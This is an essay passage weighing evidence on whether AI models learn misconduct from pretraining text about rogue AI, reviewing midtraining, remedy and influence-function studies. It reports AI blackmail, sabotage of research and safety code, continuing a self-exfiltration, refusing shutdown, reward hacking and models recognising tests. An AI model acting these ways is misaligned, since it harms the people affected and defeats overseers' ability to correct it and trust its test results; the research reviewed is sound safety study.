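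A model can apparently reach a low score through ordinary training, without special documents. OLMo 3, a published model of similar size, made the misaligned choice in 15% of article questions after its own post-training, almost as low a rate as the good documents produced in the *Alignment Pretraining* model. *Alignment Pretraining* borrowed much of its data from OLMo 3's post-training, but the comparison is loose because OLMo 3's developers trained it for longer and with additional methods.

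### Stories about good AI

The main synthetic documents in *Alignment Pretraining* mix fiction with other genres, but an appendix describes two conditions that used only stories, all about well-behaved characters.

The first set of stories consisted of old novels that the researchers had rewritten to include a kind AI. Huckleberry Finn, for example, has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The second set consisted of 28,872 stories about a virtuous being with an invented name, who was not called an AI. The researchers could then tell the model that it was this being and see whether it behaved accordingly. Each set made up 1% to 2% of midtraining and was added to filtered data.

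Both sets of stories did far worse than the synthetic documents. The researchers suggest that fiction spends many tokens on scenery and other characters, and that small models may be unable to apply a lesson from a low-stakes plot to a high-stakes decision. The rewritten novels average about 170,000 tokens each, so the AI's conduct could easily be obscured by other material. The synthetic documents also had the advantage of describing the same situations as the test.

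The one apparent success of the stories about the invented being does not show that they helped. The model trained on them misbehaved less than the unfiltered model when told that it was the being. But it had also trained on filtered data, and filtering alone had lowered the rate of misbehavior by 14 points. The right comparison is with a filtered model trained without the stories.

No model was trained on extra fiction about a villainous AI. Such fiction might have had as little effect as the good stories did, but stories about rogue AI are often about shutdown, deception and escape, which the questions also cover, so their effects might carry over more easily than those of a friendlier version of *Huckleberry Finn*. Anthropic later had more success with stories written specifically to show an AI behaving well, which suggests that the kind of story matters.

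### The same documents in a more capable model

OpenAI started with three copies of a pretrained model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one copy on 230,000 of the bad documents, about 340 million tokens, another on 230,000 good ones, and the third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training, first on examples to imitate, then through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training, which could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents.

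On the original two-option questions, the model with good documents again did best and the one with bad documents did worst. The differences were narrower than in the first study, particularly on the textbook questions, and all three models chose the aligned action much more often than the smaller models had.

Seven further tests used chat. They included tests of compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models and of deception in conversations drawn from real ChatGPT traffic, as well as a version of the blackmail scenario. On five of the seven, the models with good and bad documents scored about the same. The model with good documents did better on blackmail, but the one with bad documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being.

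More surprisingly, both models did at least as well on every chat test as the model trained on no extra documents, and substantially better on blackmail and human well-being. Even the model that had just been trained on 230,000 documents about misbehaving AI was less likely to blackmail someone. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing the popular claim about Claude, and the result is evidence against it. However, it comes from a single run in one scenario, and the model without extra documents had still been trained on the internet's usual stories about AI.

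The last group of tests had the models act as agents. Some measured covert rule-breaking, and others set programming problems that a model could pass only by cheating. The model with good documents did best on tests of falsifying logs and colluding with other agents, but worst on one that involved checking long documents. On average, the differences between the three models were not statistically significant.

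### The salience hypothesis

OpenAI proposes that both kinds of document seemed to help because they made alignment more salient to the model. A model trained on many documents about how AI systems can go wrong may learn good behaviour more easily in later training, whether the AIs in those documents behaved well or badly. This could also explain why, in the first study, including documents about badly behaved AIs throughout training produced a better finished model.

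The hypothesis leaves unclear where the model would have learned the good behaviour that the documents supposedly made easier to learn, since the reasoning training contained no safety examples. That training may have taught something useful indirectly, because scores on most of the chat tests improved during reinforcement learning. The exception was blackmail, one of the two tests on which the documents helped most, and that benefit is hard to explain by faster learning during reinforcement learning.

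There are two simpler possible explanations. The model trained without the documents also had 340 million fewer tokens of training, so documents about gardening might have had the same effect. A fourth copy trained on neutral text would have tested this. Alternatively, the documents may have taught the models to recognise a safety test, in which case the models would score better on the blackmail test without being any safer in ordinary use. OpenAI lists this possibility as something to check in future work.

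One could test the salience hypothesis by adding documents that explain alignment failures but never describe an AI choosing between good and bad actions. If the hypothesis is right, these documents should help about as much as the others, and their benefit should be small before reinforcement learning and grow during it.

### When bad text makes correction easier

Research on toxic language supports the idea that bad text can be useful. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of about a billion parameters on clean web text mixed with posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They varied the 4chan posts from 0 to 25% of the total, kept the amount of clean text constant, and trained each version twice with different random seeds.

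Before any correction, the model with 10% forum text was more toxic than the clean one, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 on a scale from 0 to 100. After DPO, it was less toxic, scoring 27.5 against 38.9. The gap was much larger when the researchers steered the models by adjusting their internal activity as they wrote. Even weak steering brought the model with forum text down to 16.3, compared with 36.3 for the clean model. But after training on example conversations, the two models scored about the same, 37.6 and 39.3, so the advantage depended heavily on the method of correction.

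Li and colleagues think that a model that has seen enough toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, which makes toxicity easier to suppress without disturbing anything else. In support of this, simple classifiers detected toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with forum posts than from that of the clean model. The benefits of steering began to shrink when forum posts exceeded 10% of the training data.

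*Alignment Pretraining* cites this work as a possible reason why its model trained on bad documents improved so much in post-training. The parallel is imperfect. Being able to recognise a fault should help most when training is meant to correct that fault, but the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse and toxic language, while the bad documents were about deception and seeking power. The explanation also has to account for the models trained on the bad documents late, which presumably learned to recognise misbehaviour too but were still worse after post-training.

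Timing also matters in other experiments. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They rewrote harmful web text to explain the danger and added examples of refusing harmful requests. Some models received this material from the start, others after 20% or 60% of training, and one group trained only on safe text.

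Before post-training, the models trained only on safe text were the most likely to comply with harmful requests under ordinary use. The safest models started with safe text and received the rewritten material partway through training. But with a method that steers the model away from harmful continuations as it generates text, models that received the material from the beginning did best. Models that received the material later also received less of it in total, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

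This is consistent with the benefit of filtering in *Alignment Pretraining*. Sam and colleagues showed that explaining harmful material can be better than removing it, but they did not include a model trained on the original harmful text, so they could not tell whether removing it is worse than leaving it in. They also measured whether a model helps a user do harm, not whether it misbehaves on its own initiative.

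A newer study, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026), used documents about misbehaving AI as a kind of protection. The team includes researchers from both *Alignment Pretraining* and the OpenAI study. They invented a marker that stands for a quarantined research setting. Their midtraining documents described AI systems that behave badly inside this setting and well everywhere else. They then trained a 120-billion-parameter model to give harmful advice, with the marker in its system prompt, and tested it without the marker.

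The model gave harmful advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model that had the same prompts but no such documents. Its average misalignment rate on six broader tests was 17%, compared with 41% for the other model. Even documents about rogue AI or misuse that didn't focus on risky advice gave some protection. Extra text about misbehaving AI can therefore reduce later misbehaviour if it teaches the model that misbehaviour belongs to a special context.

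However, the protection did not work reliably in models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts that resembled the quarantine prompt could bring back the bad behaviour. Inoculation prompting, which presents the misconduct as acceptable, worked better overall. Still, the result helps explain why safety-research transcripts could have caused problems when they leaked into Claude Opus 4's training data without the kind of framing that O'Brien and colleagues supplied.

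### Why the two main studies differ

The two main studies differ in several ways. OpenAI's models most closely match the smaller models given the documents at the very end of training.

| | *Alignment Pretraining*, documents at the very end | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
| Synthetic documents | About 500 million tokens, mixed with as much ordinary text | About 340 million tokens, with nothing mixed in |
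| Later training | Example conversations and preferences, including safety | Reasoning, mathematics and coding, without safety |
| Outcome | Two-option questions | Two-option questions, chat and agent tasks |

The two studies' results agree where they measured the same thing. Good documents improved answers to the two-option questions, bad documents made them worse, and some of the difference remained after later training. Only the chat and agent tests showed no consistent effect, and the first study did not include these because its models were not capable enough for realistic agent tasks. The simplest explanation for both results is that the documents taught models how to answer questions about AI dilemmas, and that this carried over poorly to other behaviour.

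Timing explains little of the difference, since both sets of documents were introduced just before post-training. The amounts were also similar in absolute terms, although 340 million tokens may have been a smaller share of the training data for OpenAI's model. OpenAI acknowledges that using more documents or introducing them earlier might have had more effect. Differences in later training or model size could matter more.

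*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) varied several of these factors separately, with models of up to 110 billion parameters and up to a billion tokens of midtraining. In the main experiment, a model assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. Some models were trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter that shares out the work fairly, and others on documents about dispatchers who hire the cheapest crew. Control models were trained on unrelated text of the same length.

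The researchers then trained each model on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. These examples taught the task but not which motive to follow. When the two motives later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had read about profit. Documents can therefore determine how a model behaves when its later training is consistent with either motive.

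A few contrary examples were enough to undo this. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit, the model trained on text about the charter followed it only 13% of the time. The opposite change reduced profit-seeking from 92% to 46%. Across the models tested, changing the examples usually mattered more than even large changes in the number of midtraining tokens.

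After this reversal, the model still described the charter correctly and endorsed it in chat about as often as before. The documents had a lasting effect on what the model said about its motives, but not on which crew it chose. Something similar may have happened in OpenAI's experiment, where the documents changed answers to questions about AI behaviour more reliably than they changed behaviour.

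The type of later training also mattered. In another model, documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the researchers then trained it on examples to imitate, but by only 8 points when they used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When reinforcement learning included written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then hired the cheapest crew anyway. Reinforcement learning is therefore a plausible reason for the weak effects in OpenAI's agent tests.

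Size is a less convincing explanation. Documents about the charter had no effect on a model with 4 billion parameters at any dose the researchers tried, but affected several larger ones. On two charter rules that the later examples had not covered, the documents raised compliance from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model and from 19% to 53% in the largest. If anything, the documents had a greater effect on the larger model. These comparisons mostly rest on one seed each, and the models also differ in design.

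The voyage experiment is a limited guide to rogue-AI stories because Baines and colleagues invented its world so that models would have few existing associations with it, whereas stories about rogue computers appear in many forms throughout pretraining. They also note that leading developers may have better methods than the published ones used in the experiment.

Even so, their results make Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail more plausible in one respect. Safety training that consists almost entirely of chat resembles the examples in which both motives lead to the same choice, because it doesn't show how the model should act when it has tools and a reason to misbehave. What the model learned from documents could then determine how it acts. But a few post-training tasks that rewarded success by any means could also have led to the blackmail, whatever the model had read about HAL.

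## What a successful remedy shows about the cause

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried several kinds of extra training on models that misbehaved, and some nearly stopped the misbehaviour. They then used these results to argue where the misbehaviour had come from. The remedies clearly worked in the tests, but a remedy can work without undoing the cause of the problem. For example, violent films kept some cinema-goers out of fights for an evening, but this doesn't show that a shortage of violent films causes assaults.

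### The argument for a gap in safety training

The explanation that Kutasov and colleagues favour has four parts:

1. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, so it did not cover agents with tools.
2. In situations that safety training does not cover, a model falls back on what pretraining led it to expect of AI systems.
3. Those expectations include misconduct, most likely because of science fiction.
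4. No other part of post-training taught the model to misbehave.

The claim about chat is the hardest to dispute, because Anthropic knows what it trained on. The system card for Claude Opus 4 gives a related example. When testers told the model that it had already copied itself out of Anthropic's servers, it generally carried on with the escape. Anthropic found that its ordinary training had not substantially penalised this behaviour, and it added specific countermeasures only very late.

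An early version of the same model would help with dangerous requests, such as planning terrorist attacks. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic said that it had accidentally left out a training dataset and that restoring the dataset largely solved the problem. This remedy does identify the cause, because Anthropic put back what had been missing. The stories and advice that it later used against blackmail were new, so their success is much weaker evidence of what caused the blackmail.

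A gap also explains only why nothing stopped the blackmail. The other three parts of the argument are about why the model was inclined to blackmail anyone.

### What changes with the name

Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research more often when the scenario did not call it Claude. This is the best evidence that the model fell back on something it learned before its safety training. If post-training had taught the model to misbehave, one would expect it to do so at least as often when it was called Claude, the character that post-training had shaped.

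This result counts against the idea that safety training had rewarded the wrong thing. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the fault lay in capability training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to solve problems in coding and other fields. A model may go through much of that training without anyone calling it Claude, so bad behavior learned there would not be tied to the name. The test also measured only sabotage, and Kutasov and colleagues do not report a matching result for blackmail.

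A later finding is consistent with this. The researchers trained models on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to think and behave. The models then gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and the difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can apparently learn to describe a well-behaved character without fully adopting that character.

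### Stories about well-behaved AI

The researchers tested whether pretrained expectations mattered by trying to change them. They took a model that had only been pretrained, trained it on 14 million tokens of stories about AI systems that behave well, and then trained it on a general set of chat transcripts. The comparison model had the same training without the stories. To produce the stories, they showed a pretrained model the constitution and had it continue a document that introduced a story by Claude about superintelligent AI.

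The stories were plainly fictional and did not target blackmail or the other tests. Misconduct still fell significantly in the team's honeypots, which are scenarios that give a model an opportunity to do wrong.

Larger collections had larger effects. A mixture of documents about the constitution and stories about good AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another series, a mixture of more than 300 million tokens cut it from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling as the researchers added more tokens.

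The researchers also measured how much stories added to the effect of the other documents, using about 12,000 stories (some 30 million tokens) that portrayed good "mental health" in an AI. The AI sets boundaries, copes with self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations, while the narration describes its thoughts. Adding these stories reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, although many of them were about nothing more dramatic than an awkward exchange with a user.

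Such stories made a model less likely to blackmail an executive, even though their plots had little in common with the test. We would expect this if a model's behavior as an agent depends on a general picture of what AI systems are like. But the lesson of the stories may have been closer to the test than the plots were, since staying calm would help a model that has just read about its own replacement.

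But these comparisons all added good text, and none added or removed fiction about villainous AI. Models built on the same pretrained model had all been trained on the same fiction, so comparing them can't show its effect. More documents worked better than fewer, which strengthens the case that the documents work. Stories about rogue AI would be implicated only if there were a similar trend for them, with more stories leading to more misbehavior.

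The good documents may have worked for other reasons. The model may simply have learned from them what its developer wanted. Kutasov and colleagues found that the models that remembered the constitution best also tended to blackmail least, which fits this explanation as well as theirs. The model may also have learned from the examples in the stories, much as it does in chat training. When Baines and colleagues replaced the worked examples of two rules in their documents with the same amount of general description, the documents had less effect on whether models followed those rules.

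Some of the benefit may have come from the extra training rather than from the AI's good conduct in the stories, because the comparison model was not trained on the stories or on any other text in their place. In OpenAI's experiment, which had the same weakness, even training on documents about misbehaving AI made blackmail less common.

The instructions for writing the constitution documents forbid examples of misaligned models, on the grounds that models "could learn that this is how they behave". This was a sensible precaution for text meant for a real product, but it means the researchers acted on the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment without testing it, since a test would have required the kind of document they excluded.

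The success of the stories is only weak evidence that the model learned to blackmail from fictional AIs, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the model learned to blackmail from fictional AIs or from human blackmailers. Good stories about AI would probably help in both cases, with a chance of, say, 90% if the source was fictional AIs and 80% if it was humans. Learning that the stories did help should then raise the probability that the source was fictional AIs from 50% to about 53%.

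### Advice without any stories

The researchers also tried the obvious remedy of training on situations like the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not act unethically. The figures below are averages over three honeypots, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

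| Added training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting | about 3 million | 19% |

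Training the model on thousands of correct decisions in near-copies of the test made surprisingly little difference. Transcripts worked much better when they came from a model with an extra instruction in its prompt, for example to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The researchers removed the instruction before training. In these transcripts, the AI discussed why the unethical option was wrong, whereas in the earlier ones it had often just ignored that option.

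In the advice transcripts, the user faces the dilemma. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number and suggests ways to speed up the approvals. As the last step in making these transcripts, Claude rewrote each answer to match the constitution more closely. Without that step, the transcripts barely helped, so the quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered more than the topic.

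None of this involved stories about AI. A critical LessWrong post, *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, emphasizes this. Hyperstition is the idea that writing about something helps to bring it about. The post objects that Anthropic publicly blamed internet text about evil AI while linking to research whose main success was ethical advice. It also states that the advice worked better than the stories, but the published figures can't be compared that way because the advice results are averages over three tests and start from 22%, while the story results of 65% and 19% are for blackmail alone.

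The success of the advice is not evidence against the story account either, because, as one commenter on the post argued, the best place to fix a problem need not be where it began. The result supports the claim that Claude 4's safety training lacked something important, but it does not show where the blackmail came from.

One result makes it harder to tell a gap in safety training from training that rewarded the wrong thing. The researchers tried selecting transcripts with the preference model from Anthropic's reinforcement learning, which scores the quality of answers, but this worked even less well than the selection that had reduced misconduct to 15%. Kutasov and colleagues think that the preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging how to behave in such situations. If so, more training of the same kind on agents might have rewarded some of the misconduct it was meant to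 prevent.

The advice remedy also seems to work outside Anthropic. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that training Gemini 3 Flash on similar advice led to mild to significant improvements on all the safety tests used, including a version of the agentic misalignment test. Training on documents that described Gemini's good traits helped on most but not all of them.

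The same team found that training on conversations without tools sometimes made the model worse at using tools. A test can count this as a refusal to do harm, so any remedy based on chat training could look more effective than it is. A transcript that Anthropic published from a model trained on advice looks more like a real change of judgement. The model considers using Kyle's affair, rejects the idea as manipulative, weighs four other options and accepts its replacement. However, this is a single transcript that the researchers chose.

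### Whether reinforcement learning taught it

Anyone who blames pretraining has to rule out post-training, and Anthropic reports two experiments on this. In the version for general readers, Kutasov and colleagues say they ran a scaled-down form of the company's post-training, mostly on alignment data, on a smaller model. Misconduct fell slightly and levelled off early. This is fairly good evidence that the alignment data neither taught the misconduct nor did much to remove it.

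In the other experiment, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small model. One had ordinary chat and agent training, and the other three had also trained on constitution documents. All four then went through reinforcement learning in environments (sets of graded tasks) that target harmlessness. The versions that behaved better at the start stayed better throughout, and the ordinary version improved too. They concluded that neither safety training nor capability training was the source of the problem.

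The part about capability training does not follow. Environments that reward harmless behaviour made the models behave better, but this is no reason to think environments that reward finished tasks are harmless. The ordinary version had learned from examples of mathematics and coding, but imitating good solutions is different from being rewarded for any solution that passes the checks.

Anthropic had already seen capability training go wrong in this way. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a model that had learned to cheat and then tried to sabotage the code of the safety study itself. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, it seemed aligned in chat but was still misaligned when programming. Claude 4 similarly behaved well in chat but badly in some agent scenarios. Task training that rewarded cheating, combined with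 safety training that consisted of chat, could have produced this difference even if fiction had no effect.

OpenAI's reinforcement learning came closer to a test of capability training. It improved scores on the other chat tests but not on blackmail, which leaves the question open for the one behaviour Anthropic was trying to explain. OpenAI also used different tasks from those Anthropic had used for Claude 4.

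Anthropic is best placed to settle this. It could repeat Claude 4's capability training with and without the environments most likely to reward misconduct, save copies of the model during each run, and measure how often each copy resorts to blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues describe such comparisons as normal procedure when they suspect an environment is causing problems, but they report none for this case.

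### The perfect scores of later models

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment test, according to the version for general readers. That record is less impressive for the first models in the series. According to the technical account, Anthropic trained two production models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios structured like the test. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

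Another problem with Haiku 4.5's result is that the model often remarked that it was being tested. In the system card, which Willison quotes, Anthropic therefore declined to report full results on the blackmail scenario and two others. It did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real situation of that kind.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* compares the finished model with an early stage of its post-training by looking at features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to a recognisable topic. On the misconduct tests, features for fake and fictional content had become much more active. When researchers suppressed the model's recognition of tests, it misbehaved more in some scenarios, but still no more than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1, so recognising tests explained only part of the improvement.

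Two features had become less active on these tests. One responds to the words of mystical-sounding and often harmful AI characters, and the other responds to jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training) that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic takes the reduced activity as a sign of real improvement.

It is also some of the more interesting evidence for the story account, because it suggests that something like a bad AI character was active in the model earlier in training. The researchers did not test whether those features caused any misconduct, and the features could reflect jailbreak attempts and chat logs as easily as novels.

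Models from Opus 4.5 onwards were not trained on the test-like scenarios, so their scores are better evidence that the broader remedies work. Their pretraining data may still have included descriptions of the blackmail test.

### What the experiments do support

Critics of the announcement have sometimes underrated these results. Training on documents changed how a model behaved as an agent, and the change survived ordinary chat training. For the constitution documents, it also survived reinforcement learning. Neither result would have occurred if post-training alone determined a model's behavior. Together with the effect of the name, these results make it likely that what a model learns from documents affects its behavior wherever it has had little safety training.

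The LessWrong post accepts much of this, including that some misbehaviour probably comes from playing roles learned in pretraining. But it suggests that the model draws more on human characters, such as an employee angry about being fired. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which texts matter, and the experiments did not vary those texts.

Kutasov and colleagues say that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked as well as the ones about mental health, and that they cannot fully explain why documents about the constitution work better than chat. They also warn that their tests cover only a few situations and that the methods may not carry over to more capable models. These uncertainties concern the remedy. In their list of limitations, they do not discuss whether science fiction was the source of the misconduct, which is the claim newspapers reported.

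### The missing condition

The researchers would have learned much more about the cause if they had also applied the remedy to a model pretrained without fiction about villainous AI. Suppose the ordinary model blackmails in 65% of runs, and in 19% after training on good stories. If villainous fiction is the source, the model that never read any should start much lower, perhaps at 25%, and training on good stories should lower its rate only slightly. If the source is something else, that model should start near 65% and improve about as much as the ordinary one. All the models would need the same chat-based safety training, since the explanation depends on the gap that this training leaves.

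The researchers could have added two more sets of stories at the stage where they added the good ones, which would have taken less compute than a new pretraining run. One set would be about villainous AI and the other about AI that faces no temptation, with the same length and style. If the villain stories led to a higher blackmail rate than the neutral ones, that would show that fiction can push a Claude model towards blackmail, though the fiction already on the internet might not have done so. If the villain stories made no difference, the result would be harder to interpret, because another batch may have little effect on a model already trained on thousands of stories about rogue AI.

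## Tracing behaviour back to training documents

Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers also try to work backwards from a finished model to the documents behind one of its outputs. They use data attribution to estimate how the output would change if a document had counted for slightly more or less in training. In Turner's example, an attribution method called an influence function ranked a HAL 9000 passage highest when a model said it would rather stay switched on. That ranking is much weaker evidence about the effects of fiction than it seems.

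### The formula and a small example

In training, a developer adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the average loss as small as possible. The loss on a document is high when the model predicts that document badly. If one document gets slightly more weight in the average, the best parameters shift a little, and the model's output shifts with them. The influence of the document is the rate at which the output changes as the weight increases:

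influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- z is the training document.
- θ is the full list of the trained model's parameters.
- f(θ) is the output that the researcher wants to explain, expressed as a number. It is often the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a particular reply.
- L(z, θ) is the loss on the document.
- ∇ marks a gradient, a list of how fast f or L rises as each parameter increases.
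- H, the Hessian, is a table of how the average loss curves around θ, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. Where the loss curves steeply, extra weight on a document moves the parameters only a little.
- ᵀ means that the lists on either side are multiplied entry by entry and the results added up.

The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters towards lower loss. Each document in a corpus of n documents has a weight of 1/n. Removing a document changes its weight by −1/n, so the predicted change in the output is the influence multiplied by −1/n (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*).

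A toy model has one parameter, θ, which is also its only output. θ is the model's guess, from 0 to 10, at how hostile the next AI character will be. The training data are four stories with hostility levels of 1, 2, 3 and 10. The loss on each story is half the squared difference between its level and θ, so training sets θ to the average, 4.

For the most hostile story, ∇L is 4 − 10 = −6. Both ∇f and H are 1 in this model, so the influence is −1 × 1 × −6 = 6. The formula predicts that removing the story would lower the guess by 6/4 = 1.5, from 4 to 2.5, but a model retrained on the other three stories would guess 2. It also predicts that adding a second copy of the story would raise the guess by 1.5, to 5.5, but the average of the five would be 5.2.

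The estimates are wrong because the formula extends a straight line from the current model, while the true relationship is curved. Influence scores are therefore most accurate for tiny changes in the weight given to training documents and can be badly wrong for large ones, such as removing every story about rogue AI.

### Approximations for large models

The Hessian is a table with an entry for every pair of parameters. A model with 52 billion parameters has about 2.7 billion trillion entries, which makes the table far too large to store or invert. Researchers therefore approximate it, often with EK-FAC, which treats each layer of the network separately and builds that layer's part of the table from two much smaller tables. They also have to compute a gradient for every document they score, so they usually search only part of the corpus.

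The formula also assumes that training ended at a single best setting of the parameters. In practice, developers stop earlier, and many different settings would do about equally well. Researchers therefore replace the Hessian with a similar matrix that they can always invert, but the score then estimates something different. It estimates how the finished model would change if it were adjusted slightly to fit the document better, while its parameters and other predictions stayed close to what they were. A model trained from the start without the document could differ in ways that this estimate misses, especially if the document had its effect early in training.

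In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on several tasks and found that the method did poorly on most. They blamed its approximations, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning and, more fundamentally, the fact that a change in a model's parameters need not produce a corresponding change in its behaviour.

### The model that refused to be shut down

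The HAL result comes from *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), the first study to apply the method to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. In one conversation, a user told an AI assistant that an experiment was over and asked it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refused, saying it enjoyed living and learning. The researchers then searched at least 10 million passages of pretraining text for those that made this reply more likely.

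The results depended on the size of the model. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary for general readers, contrasts the smallest model with the largest. For the smallest, with 810 million parameters, the top passages shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the reply but little else. One was about the Anglican Church in the American colonies. For the largest model, many of the top passages were related to the reply in theme.

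The highest-ranked passage for the largest model comes from *2010: Odyssey Two*, Arthur C. Clarke's sequel to *2001*. In it, Hal counts down to an engine firing, says it enjoys working with human beings, and asks why the crew has to leave. Hal is lonely but does not refuse to be shut down. Hal's murders happen in the previous book.

Second came a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert and facing a snake. Of the ten passages that Grosse and colleagues printed, only four involve an AI or a robot:

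- the scene with Hal
- a list of stock chatbot replies, such as "I do not hate"
- a story about an assistant called Joe, which freezes its owner's bank cards for the owner's own good
- an online comment thread with a machine from space

Joe is the only one of these that clearly acts against its user's wishes. The other passages include an alien deciding whether humanity should continue to exist, a dialogue between geometric shapes, an account of a disputed truck sale, and an argument about abortion and consent.

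Grosse and colleagues describe the influential passages as largely science fiction about humanlike AI that often has some desire for self-preservation. The printed list is more mixed. The researchers also left out passages whose scores came from just a few tokens because these often seemed irrelevant, but they could not tell whether the high scores were errors.

For two other outputs, the top passages were nearly all non-fiction articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One article explained why a robot sent to fetch coffee might disable its own off switch. In one of the outputs, the assistant planned to make paperclips as a superintelligent agent would, and in the other it said that its goal was to gain resources and power. Taken at face value, the rankings support Turner's concern about safety researchers' writing at least as much as they support blaming novels.

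The high ranking of the document about the man in the desert also fits poorly with the story account, because it suggests that some of the refusal may come from imitating people.

Grosse and colleagues saw the rankings as evidence that the assistant was imitating text rather than planning how to survive, since none of the top passages were about complex plans. They called this evidence weak. A model could have learned to plan from many examples, none of which would rank near the top. For the same reason, rankings would be weak evidence against the explanation that Claude blackmailed Kyle because it was pursuing the goal in its prompt.

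The scores are also limited because they come from pretrained models, none of them a version of Claude. The assistant was larger than any of these models and had been post-trained. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret the scores as showing what made the refusal a possible reply before post-training. The scores don't explain why the finished assistant gave that reply rather than another.

### Choosing examples that make a model better or worse

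In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used influence scores to change how models behave. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave much more widely. They fine-tuned OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 45% of a set of unrelated test questions.

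The researchers estimated how much each example had contributed to those answers, removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model. They repeated each retraining with 12 different seeds.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The 20% with the highest influence | about 40% |
| The 20% with the lowest influence | almost 55% |

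Removing a random fifth of the data made almost no difference, so the other changes must have depended on which examples the researchers removed. Removing the examples that a classifier rated as looking most harmful also had no significant effect, so the influence scores contained information that the classifier's ratings did not.

The most influential training examples differed between models. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's training data using scores computed on Qwen or Llama models, it usually worked less well than filtering with OLMo's own scores. For career advice, scores from some pairs of models were negatively correlated, while scores from different seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. A ranking of training examples from a small research model may therefore be a poor guide to what influenced Claude Opus 4.

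The researchers could not explain why some examples mattered more. The more influential ones tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by those qualities worked less well than selecting by influence. The least influential examples also taught the model less of the bad career advice itself, so part of the difference may come from how well the model learned its task.

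### Similar wording and disagreeing methods

The passage about the colonial church ranked highly because of its wording, and similar problems can occur with larger models. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) describe a model that answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon. Its reply also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence scores linked the reply to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food, which had little to do with what was wrong with the reply.

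In their alternative, f in the formula is the strength of a concept rather than the probability of a particular reply. The researchers identify a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as "evil", then estimate how each training example affects activity in that direction. For the revenge question, this method pointed to training data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

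Kowal and colleagues checked the scores by retraining on four datasets in which half the examples were bad. Removing the highest-scoring examples made the models less evil, as rated by an automated judge, and this worked better with Concept Influence scores than with scores from ordinary influence functions. Training on only the highest-scoring 10% to 20% of examples sometimes produced a worse model than training on all of them.

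But a researcher who uses Concept Influence has to choose the concept. Choosing "fictional rogue AI" would probably turn up stories about rogue AI, whether or not they had caused the blackmail. It would be safer to choose a concept such as coercion and define it with examples that involve no AI, so that fiction about AI ranks highly only if it contributes to coercion in general.

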